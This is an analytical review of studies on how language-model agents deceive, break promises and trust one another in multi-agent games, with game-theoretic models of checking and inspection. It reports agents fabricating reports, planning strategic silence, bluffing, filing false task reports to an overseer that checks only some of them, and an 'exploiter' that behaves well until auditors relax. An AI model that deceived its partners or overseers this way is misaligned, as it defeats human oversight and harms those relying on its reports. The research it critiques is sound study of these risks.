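Shi's settlement simulation provides the most detailed evidence of how language-model agents mislead each other in a resource-gathering world. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, presents the same experiment as a test of whether the planned deception in earlier studies came from the models or from the games they played.

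### Four scouts and a settlement

Four agents, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scout for a settlement that starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water and uses one unit of each per round. If either runs out, everyone loses. The scouts start in four regions that form a ring. The forest has one unit of food, the river one of food and four of water, the mines three of gold, and the plains nothing. Each round, the program adds an event to one region at random, such as a find of water or an approaching drought, and only agents in that region can see it. A scout therefore often knows something the others need but can't check without travelling.

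Each of the ten rounds has two phases. In the first, every agent writes a private plan and may send one public and one private message. Each message must be a report about a region or a promise to another agent. In the second, the agents read their messages and choose to move, gather one unit, deposit supplies in the settlement or stay where they are. They receive summaries of only the last two rounds.

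Shi varied only the agents' one-sentence goals. Aligned agents had to ensure the settlement survived, while competitive agents had to finish with more resources than anyone else. Mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that had to visit all four regions. Each type of group played 50 games, or 2,000 agent-rounds (one agent in one round).

Fixed rules classified the reports as deceptive or not. A second language model then compared each private plan with what the agent did next. It counted deception as premeditated only if the plan described the same kind of deception, or if the agent planned to withhold information and then stayed silent. Other deceptive rounds counted as impulsive.

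| | All aligned | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of checkable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with impulsive deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Agent-rounds with premeditated deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Premeditated rounds without a deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
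| Games in which the settlement survived | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Aligned agents sent the most deceptive messages, even though they had the least reason to mislead anyone. Competitive agents mostly kept quiet and hoarded resources. They sent less than half as many messages as aligned agents, spent 71% of their actions gathering (against 56%) and made deposits about half as often.

### What the rules count as a false report

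The rules compare each report with its sender's log and count it as fabrication if it describes a region the sender never visited or mentions resources or events missing from the log. An appendix to Shi's thesis suggests that almost all the deception was fabrication, which accounted for 31.86 percentage points of the 32.44% deception rate it gives for aligned groups. The headline rates therefore depend mainly on how well the rules identify fabrication.

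The main weakness of the published counts is that they include true second-hand information as fabrication, although passing on news is part of cooperating. Aligned agents send about twice as many messages as competitive ones, so they also receive more news that they could pass on. The counts don't separate relayed reports from invented ones, and honest relaying could account for some of the gap between 28.65% and 21.65%.

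Other details of the rules may also inflate the rates. The word "found" counts as a claim that a discovery event took place, so the rules, read literally, would flag a scout that says it "found" food that had been in the forest since the start. Accurate reports that a region is empty count as unverifiable and are excluded from the total. If a scout sends three of these and one false report, its deception rate is 100% instead of 25%.

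This last rule may help explain why an agent's starting position made such a difference. In aligned groups, the rates were 18% for the scout that started in the forest, 23% at the river, 38% in the empty plains and 39% in the mines. Shi found a similar pattern in competitive groups and thinks that position or turn order contributes. The scout in the mines had gold to report, so missing reports of empty land can't fully explain the difference.

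The fabrication rate also rose between the first and last rounds, from 15.3% to 31.8% in aligned groups, from 5.0% to 35.7% in mixed ones and from 8.3% to 41.3% in competitive ones, although the last figure is based on only 46 messages. Shi interprets the rise as a response to pressure as supplies shrink, but concedes that the approaching end of the game and the growing number of threats could also be responsible. The pressure was not severe, at least for aligned agents, whose settlements always survived and finished with an average of about five units of food and four of water. Agents also have more second-hand news to pass on late in the game, and more regions may have been stripped by then. Both could raise the measured rate without any agent becoming less honest.

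Another reason to give the exact percentages little weight is that the same appendix reports different figures for the same three conditions. Its deception rates are 32.44% for aligned groups, 22.37% for mixed and 17.51% for competitive. Its premeditation rate for competitive groups is 42.35% of agent-rounds, compared with 24.65% in the main results. Shi mentions revisions to the classifier, which probably explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, aligned agents sent the largest share of deceptive messages and competitive agents planned the most deception. The appendix shows the same contrast for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini.

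### Invention without a plan

A log from a run with GPT-5.4-mini may help explain why aligned agents sent so many unsupported reports if they weren't scheming. In the first round of a game, an agent with the aligned goal was in the forest, which held one unit of food and no water, but it reported finding three units of water. It had not yet heard from anyone and had nothing to gain from a false report, which could endanger the settlement it was supposed to protect.

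Shi hypothesizes that agents in this position produce a plausible report because they are writing a message and lack the observations to fill it. Consistent with this, impulsive deception was more than four times as common as premeditated deception in aligned groups, and the agents' plans typically showed no intention to invent anything. On this account, an agent's goal affects how often it sends messages, and each message is another chance to make something up. This would explain most of the difference in deception per agent-round, but sending fewer messages doesn't by itself explain why competitive agents also deceived less per message.

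If deception requires a false belief in the listener and a benefit to the deceiver, few of these reports clearly qualify. Shi did not measure whether the other scouts believed the reports or whether the sender gained from them. The 28.65% is better read as the share of reports that the sender's own observations don't support. Such reports are still a serious fault in a scout, but guessing may need a quite different remedy from deliberate deception.

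Shi did not vary the audience, although doing so would help separate habit from intent. The closest comparison in the data is between public and private messages. Private messages were deceptive more often in every type of group (40.3% against 24.9% in aligned groups, 27.9% against 18.6% in mixed and 43.7% against 16.3% in competitive). Shi thinks the models may have learned from human text that people are more accountable for what they say in public. That is possible, but competitive agents sent only 87 private messages in all, and the agents chose which channel to use. They may have used private messages more for passing on news, which would count as fabrication.

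### Planned silence

Competitive agents planned deception in about a quarter of their rounds. In 92.9% of those rounds they sent no deceptive message, and either said nothing or said something true but incomplete. In a run with the smaller model, for example, a competitive agent planned to take the last food in its region and keep "detailed resource timing private", then sent no message. Shi calls this strategic silence, and in the message log it looks the same as having nothing to report.

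The food patch example suggests that agents that want resources for themselves will stay silent, but here the prompt also encouraged silence. Shi describes the prompt as not mentioning deception, honesty or strategy, but every round agents are told to think about "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and then to give a strategy that covers what they will and won't share. All agents, whatever their goal, are also told that the game ranks them by personal gold if the settlement survives. This ranking may be why one agent whose only goal was to visit all four regions planned to conceal how much water it had found, reasoning that secrecy would help it "stay ahead".

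Agents in every condition got the same invitation to withhold information, so it can't explain why competitive agents planned silence so much more often than aligned ones. But the invitation makes the absolute rates hard to apply to agents whose prompts don't include it.

Whether the silence deceived anyone depends on what the other agents expected. In the all-competitive groups, agents sent only three to five messages each per game, so the others had little reason to conclude from an agent's silence that its region was empty. In the mixed groups, the two aligned agents sent nine or ten each and the competitive agent sent fewer than three. Agents used to regular reports might well take silence to mean there was nothing to report, so silence was more likely to be deceptive in mixed groups. Shi didn't measure what the other agents inferred in either kind of group.

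### Promises the models did not choose

Agents in the settlement could also make promises, but the classifier checked only their reports. The main evidence on broken promises comes from simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from six developers in six games, each played once by groups of three to five. In the prompt, they told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. They assigned these announcements instead of letting the models make them, and worked through the possible combinations so that all models faced the same choices.

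In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. Suppose three players all announce that they will contribute everything. If they keep their word, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one of them contributes nothing instead, it ends up with 10 and the other two get 5 each.

Models broke their assigned promises in 56.6% of cases on average. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

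A model that ignored its announcements altogether would still break them 66.7% of the time, which makes these figures less dramatic. Three of the games offer two options and three offer six (the numbers from 0 to 5), and the researchers assigned each option equally often. Such a model would therefore break its announcement 50% of the time in the first three games and 83% of the time in the others. GPT-5-mini's rates matched all three of these percentages, and most of the other models had somewhat lower rates. The average of 56.6% thus suggests that assigned promises only weakly influenced the models, but it doesn't suggest that they set out to break them.

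Models broke promises in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, and in 38.4% of the cases where their gain would harm the group. The two kinds of case mostly came up in different games, so the difference may not be due to concern for the group.

To test whether the models recognised that they were breaking promises, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale. A score of 1 means the reasoning never mentions the announcement, and 2 means it mentions the announcement but not the departure from it. Scores of 4 and 5 require explicit talk of lying or betrayal, or strategic reasoning, such as noting that nobody can see the move. For the majority of models, most broken promises scored 1 or 2. The share scoring 1 ranged from 18.6% for Qwen3-235B to 83.3% for GPT-5-mini, which fits the calculation above.

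Shi and colleagues conclude that when models broke promises, they mostly did so without reflecting, by choosing the action with the best payoff. The evidence supports this for announcements that a model is merely told it has made. It is weaker evidence of what the models detected, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may detect a conflict without writing it down.

### Promises made over ten rounds

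Models seemed much more calculating when they wrote their own announcements. In Shi's repeated games, five agents play one of the same six games for ten rounds, making a private plan before each announcement. After each round, they see what everyone did and rate their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The models were GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

The clearest results come from the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 points to the person eating it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 points and pays only 1.2 more, so the expensive dish is always better for the individual.

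Five GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game, and 99.9% of those breaches were premeditated. The premeditated share also exceeded 90% in several other combinations of model and game. But no model was consistently dishonest. Claude broke 61.9% of its promises when somebody had to volunteer for a sacrifice, and none in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke every promise in the first round and only 6% in the second.

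The contrast with the one-shot games has several possible causes. An agent that writes its own announcement has to think about what to say. In the planning stage, the agent also has to give its intended action and its intended announcement separately, so any difference between them shows up as premeditation. The two experiments also used different models.

The premeditation rates for the repeated games and the settlement aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of broken promises and the second is a share of all agent-rounds. As a share of rounds with any deception, premeditation in the settlement was 80% for competitive groups, 45% for mixed groups and 19% for aligned groups. Competitive agents were thus nearly as likely to plan their deception as agents in the repeated games, but they could carry it out by saying nothing, whereas every agent in the repeated games had to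 announce something.

A high rate of broken promises doesn't always mean that anyone was exploited, or even fooled. In the diner's dilemma, five Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises about what they would order, yet earned 2.99 points each on average. Under the game's rules, a group's average payoff is 2 points plus the share of cheap orders, so about 99% of their orders must have been cheap. They must mostly have announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which benefits everyone else at the table, although Shi describes them as doing the reverse. The GPT-5.2 agents earned exactly 2 points, so they did promise the cheap dish and order the expensive one. But they rated their trust in each other between 1.0 and 1.2, close to the minimum, so it's doubtful that any of them believed the promises.

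Promises did more damage when different models played together. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These payoffs are consistent with Llama ordering the cheap dish in roughly three rounds out of ten in the first group and half the rounds in the second, while the others always ordered the expensive one. Shi attributes this to Llama treating announcements as plans to coordinate on, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcements.

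This did not show in the agents' trust ratings. Llama's average trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.08 in the first half of the game to 3.27 in the second, although it was still losing out to them. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both soon began to announce openly that they would order the expensive dish. They kept ordering it, and their trust in each other rose to about 4. Shi concludes that the ratings track how well an agent's announcements predict its actions, not whether it cooperates.

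### Threats, diversions and betrayals

The sustainability game run by Bhandary and colleagues again combines declarations of intent with a shared resource. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents, each with about five neighbours in a network, play for up to 40 turns. Each starts with ten blocks of clean industry, five of polluting industry and five of military power. An agent can declare that it will attack a particular neighbour on its next turn, or that it will attack nobody.

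Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did. They define a bluff as a threat that the agent doesn't carry out, a diversion as an attack on a different neighbour from the one threatened, and a backstab as an attack that follows a declaration of peace. When the prompt said nothing about lying, 44% of declarations didn't match the later action, compared with 65% when it allowed lying. Diversions accounted for most of this increase, doubling from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs made up only 0.4% to 2% of declarations in all conditions.

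Many of these mismatches may be changed plans. An agent with five military blocks might threaten a neighbour that has three, only for the neighbour to build up to six by the next turn. If the agent sensibly calls off the attack, that counts as a bluff, and if it attacks a weaker neighbour instead, that counts as a diversion. The 44% therefore can't be read as a rate of lying. The effect of permission to lie is better evidence of deception, because the rules of the game stay the same and chance events are unlikely to account for 21 extra percentage points. Even so, permission may have made the agents less careful about keeping to their declarations.

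The low rate of backstabbing is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all declarations, including threats, and an agent can only backstab after promising peace. If few agents promised peace, there would be few backstabs no matter how treacherous the agents were. Bhandary and colleagues speculate that the models avoid open betrayal because it risks retaliation, which they might have learned from game theory in their training data.

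Declarations helped to preserve the biosphere, which ran out in 7% of runs with them and 40% without. But attacks rose slightly with declarations, from 303 to 334 per run, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. The agents may have preserved the biosphere partly by eliminating each other, much as the learners in Harvest preserved their orchard by shooting each other out of the game.

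In some runs, agents also received an accurate record of how truthful each neighbour had been. This raised the share of the biosphere left at the end from 40% to 54% when the prompt didn't mention lying, and from 46% to 61% when it allowed lying. No run with the record ended in extinction, compared with 13% of runs without it. The overall rate of mismatches hardly changed. Only backstabs became rarer, and they were already very rare. The agents may have used the record to decide whose threats to take seriously, though the experiment doesn't test this.

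In the paper's detailed results, telling agents how much of the biosphere was left reduced neither depletion nor lying. The abstract reports that it reduced depletion, and the introduction adds that it reduced lying, but the detailed results are the better guide. When the biosphere started out large, 57% of it remained at the end if agents knew its size, compared with 73% if they didn't. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that agents consumed less cautiously once they knew the stock was safe. When the biosphere started out small, it ran out in every run, although informed agents attacked less (223 attacks per run instead of 284). Between 65% and 70% of declarations were false with or without the information, but informed agents bluffed more and used fewer diversions. There were only five runs per condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

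### Agents told to deceive

Other experiments assign an agent the role of deceiver, so it clearly has a reason to mislead. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 games of Among Us in which Meta's Llama 3.2 played every part. The impostors mostly made vague or hedged statements that they could defend later, and rarely said anything plainly false. They deceived more under social pressure, but this didn't reliably help them win.

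Nearly all deceptive messages from Shi's aligned scouts, who had nobody to deceive, were fabrications. Part of this contrast comes from Shi's definitions, which are much stricter about unsupported reports than about vague wording.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave pairs of agents run by Google's Gemma 3 12B one of three personas. Benevolent agents don't deceive or exploit others, neutral agents simply maximise their payoff, and deceptive agents are told to mislead. The pairs played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could send a message after each choice. The program reversed 10% of choices at random, so an agent could never be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

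Besides counting lies, the researchers measured how much a message reveals about the sender's next action. If M is the message, A the next action and X what both players did in the current round, this quantity, the mutual information, is

I(M; A | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | M, X),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If an agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, a listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A message that always reveals the choice removes all of it and scores 1, while a message unrelated to the choice scores 0.

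Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits of information, those from neutral agents 0.49 and those from deceptive agents 0.02. Deceptive agents also broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1% and benevolent agents none.

Mutual information improves on a count of mismatches by showing whether a listener could learn anything from the messages. But it measures informativeness rather than honesty. An agent that always did the opposite of what it said would score as high as a perfectly honest one, since a listener could learn to reverse its messages. An agent that always cooperated and always said so would score zero, because a listener would learn nothing new from its messages. The deceptive agents scored low partly for a similar reason. They defected most of the time, and if an agent defects in 95% of rounds whatever happened before, the uncertainty about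 its action is only 0.29 bits, so even completely honest messages couldn't score higher than that. The measure is therefore most useful alongside a lie rate.

The experiment also casts doubt on private reasoning as evidence of intent. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tried to predict from the words of a deceptive agent's private reasoning whether it meant to keep a promise to cooperate, and did no better than chance. The agent meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises, so the test is limited, but it's a reason for caution about the private plans in Shi's experiments. The model's internal activations perfectly separated the promises it meant to keep from those it didn't. But the researchers recorded the activations as the model stated its choice, so they may show only which action it was about to pick rather than an intention to deceive.

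Messages helped neutral agents return to cooperation after both players had defected. They did so 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. In a second game, four agents share a resource and choose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. If too few of them clean, the apples stop growing. In this game, messages helped the deceiver instead. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which they harvested.

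Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference to what a victim can do about a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can stop cooperating with the one partner that lied to it. In the shared orchard, the honest agents could not stop the cheat from harvesting, and they would lose their own apples too if they quit cleaning.

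## When agents check what they are told

A scout in Shi's settlement that hears of food by the river can confirm the report only by going there, which uses up its move for the round. Checking nearly always takes time in this way, so an agent that checks every report has little time left to gather. But if it never checks, the others have a reason to lie to it. Agents therefore gain more from checking when lies are common, while frequent checking reduces what liars gain.

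Simulations also differ in whether agents develop checking themselves or get it from their designers. In Garbus and Pollack's campfire simulation, the trading agents had no "check" action, but they learned to take back their own food when a partner left none. Such cases are rare. Designers usually make checking an available action or build it into the agents, which can then learn at most how often to use it.

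### The inspection game

Game theorists model the problem with the inspection game. A sender either reports honestly or lies. A listener, who doesn't know which, either checks the report or acts on it. The listener loses c by checking and L by acting on a lie. The sender gains g from an undetected lie and loses P if the lie is detected.

| | Listener checks | Listener trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Sender lies | Sender −P, listener −c | Sender +g, listener −L |
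| Sender is honest | Sender 0, listener −c | Both 0 |

As long as the listener loses less by checking than by being deceived, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the sender always lies, the listener should check, but then the sender should be honest. If the sender is always honest, the listener should stop checking, and then the sender should lie again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random with probabilities that make the other side's two options equally good.

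Let x be the probability of a lie and y the probability of a check. A check costs the listener c whatever the sender does, while trusting costs it xL on average. These are equal when

x = c / L.

An honest sender gets 0, and a liar gets (1 − y)g − yP on average. These are equal when

y = g / (g + P).

Suppose that a listener uses 1 unit of resources to check a message (c = 1) and loses 10 by believing a lie (L = 10), while a sender gains 4 from a lie that is believed (g = 4) and loses 6 when caught (P = 6). Senders then lie 10% of the time and listeners check 40% of the time. If the penalty rises to 16, listeners check only 20% of the time, but senders still lie 10% of the time. The harsher penalty would make lying a losing bet at the old rate of checking, so listeners can save resources by checking less, until lying breaks even again.

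Listeners gain nothing from the harsher penalty. They lose an average of 1 per report under either penalty, and the share of reports that are undetected lies rises from 6% to 8%. Lowering c, the amount a listener gives up to check a report, would help more. If c fell to 0.5, only 5% of reports would be lies.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the same result for citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may catch them. The paradox in their title is that the size of the penalty does not affect the crime rate. Their penalty is gross, so it corresponds to g + P here.

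The result assumes that both sides know the payoffs, choose without seeing each other's choice, and have no shared past or future, and that checks never fail. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes "imperfect" versions of the game, in which an inspector may raise a false alarm or miss a violation. If checks in the first example miss a fifth of lies but raise no false alarms, the equilibrium moves to lying 12.5% of the time and checking 50% of the time.

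Cheap talk carries no penalty of its own, so the game also needs a fine, a deposit that a liar forfeits, or a partner that will refuse to cooperate in future.

A listener does better if it can commit to a rate of checking in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector that must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. If the inspector can commit to its equilibrium strategy, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. In the example with P = 6, a listener that reliably checked slightly more than 40% of reports would make honesty the sender's best choice, and the listener's average loss would fall from 1 to about 0.4. With P = 16, it would need to check only about 20% and would lose about 0.2, so a harsher penalty does help a listener that can commit. Keeping the commitment is hard, because once the sender is honest,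 every check is wasted.

### A fixed rate of checking

A program that always checks the same share of reports is committed in this sense, but it deters lying only if the share is large enough. In one person's informal experiment, a learning agent reported completed building tasks to an overseer programmed to check 30% of reports. The agent gained 100 from a false report that went undetected and lost 50 if the overseer caught it, so a lie was worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 on average. To deter lying, the overseer would have had to check more than 100 / (100 + 50), or two thirds, of the reports.

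After 5 million training steps, 54% of the agent's reports were false, even though honest attempts at the tasks succeeded 90% of the time. The experimenter was shocked and concluded that agents deceive when they have the opportunity, not only when they can't succeed honestly. But the result was predictable from the payoffs, because the agent could make a false report and still complete real tasks, collecting rewards for both.

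This run is weak evidence for anything beyond that arithmetic. The experimenter had not repeated it from other random starting points. The stated payoffs also imply a total reward of about 8,300 per episode, but the experimenter reported 5,131, so something else must have affected the agent's reward. The overseer could not learn, whereas a listener in the inspection game would have checked more once half the reports were false.

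### Why lying and checking can go in circles

Agents that learn or imitate may never reach the mixed equilibrium. Suppose that there are many senders and many listeners, and that on each side agents copy others that are doing better. In the notation used here, and leaving out constants that set the speed, Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations for the share of liars x and the share of checkers y become

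dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g − y(g + P)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[Lx − c].

With the numbers from the first example, lying spreads whenever fewer than 40% of listeners check, and checking spreads whenever more than 10% of senders lie. If half the senders lie and half the listeners check, lying declines while checking grows. Once fewer than 10% of senders lie, checking is no longer worth the money, so fewer listeners do it. When fewer than 40% check, lying spreads again and the cycle repeats.

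Ishikawa and Fontanari show that the two shares circle the equilibrium indefinitely without getting closer to it. Their averages over a full cycle are exactly c/L and g/(g + P). A researcher who looked only at long-run averages could conclude that the agents had settled at 10% lies when they were swinging between honesty and widespread deceit. Raising the penalty doesn't change the average share of lies, but it can make the swings worse. In one of the paper's examples, where half the citizens start out as criminals, peak crime approaches 100% when the penalty is very large.

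Individual learners of the kind used in Gathering nearly always take the action with the highest estimated value, so they can't deliberately lie, say, 10% of the time. They are more likely to switch between lying almost always and almost never as their listeners' habits change.

Chance also matters in small populations. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied others in their own group until one behaviour had died out in each. Crime nearly always disappeared when the penalty was very large or barely exceeded the gain from crime (P close to zero, in the notation used here). Penalties in between were the least effective. When penalties are light, almost all inspectors must inspect to deter crime, so the share who do swings close to 100%. Chance can then eliminate the few who don't, after which crime dies out and cannot return.

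Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that chance restores the deterrent effect of high penalties. This result depends on agents that only copy each other, so a behaviour that dies out never returns. Learners that try a random action a tenth of the time would keep reintroducing both lies and unchecked trust, so the cycles are probably a better guide to how they would behave.

### Trust as checking less often

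When the same two agents meet many times, a listener can use its partner's record to decide whether to check. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, define trust in this way, as checking a partner less often after it has proved cooperative. In their model, agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasts 50 rounds on average. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round to each player, and a defector earns 2 from a cooperator, who loses 1. To find out whether a partner really cooperated, an agent has to pay 0.25. There are five strategies:

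| Strategy | What it does | When it pays to check |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | Never |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Trusting cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner has cooperated three times more than it has defected, then simply cooperates. If it later catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good | Every round at first, then a quarter of the time |
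| Trust exploiter | Cooperates until its partner should trust it, then always defects | Only in the first few rounds |

Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, tit-for-tat spends 12.5 units on checks and a trusting cooperator spends about 3.7. But checking less makes it easier for an exploiter to get away with defecting. By the model's payoff formulas, if trusting cooperators check a quarter of the time, an exploiter gets away with about four defections and earns about 10 units over the whole game, less than the 46 or so that two trusting cooperators each earn together. If they check only one round in fifty, the exploiter gets away with about 31 defections and earns about 64 units, more than the 49 that trusting cooperators earn with each other.

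Han and colleagues tested the strategies in a population of 100 agents that tend to copy more successful agents and occasionally switch strategies at random. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when a check cost up to about 0.3. When checks were expensive, agents that always defected took over. Trusting cooperators did best with a moderate rate of checking, since frequent checks wasted money and rare ones left them open to exploitation. Where checks were cheap but trusting agents seldom made them, adding the two trust-based strategies reduced cooperation, because tit-for-tat had been limiting defectors quite well on its own.

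Higher stakes also favoured exploiters when games were short. When Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 1,000 and cut the average game to 20 rounds, exploiters became by far the most common type. In longer games the trusting cooperators persisted, because many rounds of cooperation made up for the few in which they were cheated.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to two milder dilemmas. In the snowdrift game, each player would like the other to do the work but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates but gives a low payoff if it doesn't. Trusting cooperators were common in all three games. They raised cooperation most where the temptation to defect was high, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They made little difference in the stag hunt because, once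 cooperation is established there, agents that always cooperate do well without losing any payoff to checks.

When agents sometimes made the wrong move by accident, trust raised cooperation even in the stag hunt, and in the prisoner's dilemma it helped most when about 2% to 3% of moves were mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players punish every mistake, and each punishment provokes another. A trusting cooperator doesn't notice mistakes in rounds it doesn't check, so cooperation survives many of them. Cutting the rate of checking from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the two milder games but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where failing to check does more harm.

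Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its auditors relax. Their exploiters are unusually well informed, since they know exactly when a partner will start to trust them. Han and colleagues describe this as the worst case for trust. But exploiters get only one chance with each partner, because a trusting cooperator that has caught a defection never trusts again. Both papers fix the threshold for trust and the later rate of checking. Evolution in these models shows that checking less can outcompete the other four strategies, but the strategy was built into the models rather than invented by the population.

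### Language models that pay to check

Perret and colleagues suggest measuring trust in experiments by how often someone pays to check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, does this with language models. Four agents are locked in a room and need a four-part password to get out. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the program eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

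Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that makes it right or wrong in chosen games. Chen compared models that carried a written summary from game to game with the same models without memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in first game only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D after its failure |
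|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, four of the models checked roughly 60% to 85% less with memory than without it. GPT-5.4-mini cut back less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut back at all. Chen interprets the drop as trust in a partner that has proved reliable.

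But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly stopped checking their own copies, not D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 checked D's puzzle only about 0.2 times per game, so D can account for very little of its drop in checks from 2.80 to 0.42. The same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus cut its checks of D from about 1.2 per game to 0.2, but that is less than a third of its total reduction. The results are better described as trust in a team that keeps escaping. Some of the drop could also come from learning how the game works, since an agent that remembers escaping in one round may volunteer sooner.

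The models checked more when D had failed, so Chen rejects the idea that they merely learned to save coins. The comparison with a flawless D supports this for most of the models. After a single mistake by D in the first game, GPT-5.1 checked nearly three times as often over the following games as it did with a flawless D, and almost half of its checks were on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro reacted even more strongly. One early failure did not change how often Claude Sonnet checked or whom it checked, but Sonnet did check more (2.87 times per game) when D failed twice after three games without an error. Chen ran only five series of games per model with a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures, so small differences are weak evidence.

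The timing of failures also mattered. After D failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D failed in games one and five instead, the figure was 24%, even though the second failure was more recent. Chen suggests that after two failures in a row, the model simply writes in its summary that D is unreliable, but that it doesn't do so after scattered failures. An agent that cheats now and then might therefore attract less suspicion than one that cheats the same number of times in a row, although D's failures were all honest mistakes.

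Too much checking was dangerous in this game. In the runs where D failed at least once, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and only 44% of its agents survived, compared with 1.9 checks and 84% for GPT-5.1. Nearly all the Flash deaths happened because nobody had volunteered. The result shows that checking can use up time as well as coins, but the rules penalize hesitation so heavily that it doesn't show constant checking is a mistake in general.

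The rules of Chen's game let agents check what they were told and gave them a reason to save coins, but the agents checked reliable teams less without being told to. Iftode reports in *What happens when 21 AI agents try to cheat each other* that agents in a simulated job market also came to check newcomers and trust old partners, but gives no figures.

### A supervisor that keeps a trust score

Asking a model how much it trusts another agent is easier than making it spend resources on checks, but the answers are harder to interpret. In *Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up while another supervised it. The worker had up to three attempts at each task. Random events added pressure, such as news that some of the survey data was missing. After each attempt,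 the supervisor updated a trust score between −1 and 1, starting from 0. After the last task, a third model read the whole history and marked which attempts were deceptive.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 models as the worker, with 20 runs each. The share of attempts that were deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Models that deceived more ended up less trusted. DeepSeek V3's average trust score over the 14 tasks was below −0.75, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which deceived in 25% of its attempts, kept a comparatively high average.

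Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust. It probably does, but a weak worker could produce the same pattern. Under the supervisor's instructions, consistently poor work can also lower trust, and a model that struggles with a task has more reason to make things up. The measures of trust and deception are also not independent, because the third model saw the supervisor's feedback when it decided what was deceptive. A complaint about invented figures may have led it to mark the attempt as deceptive.

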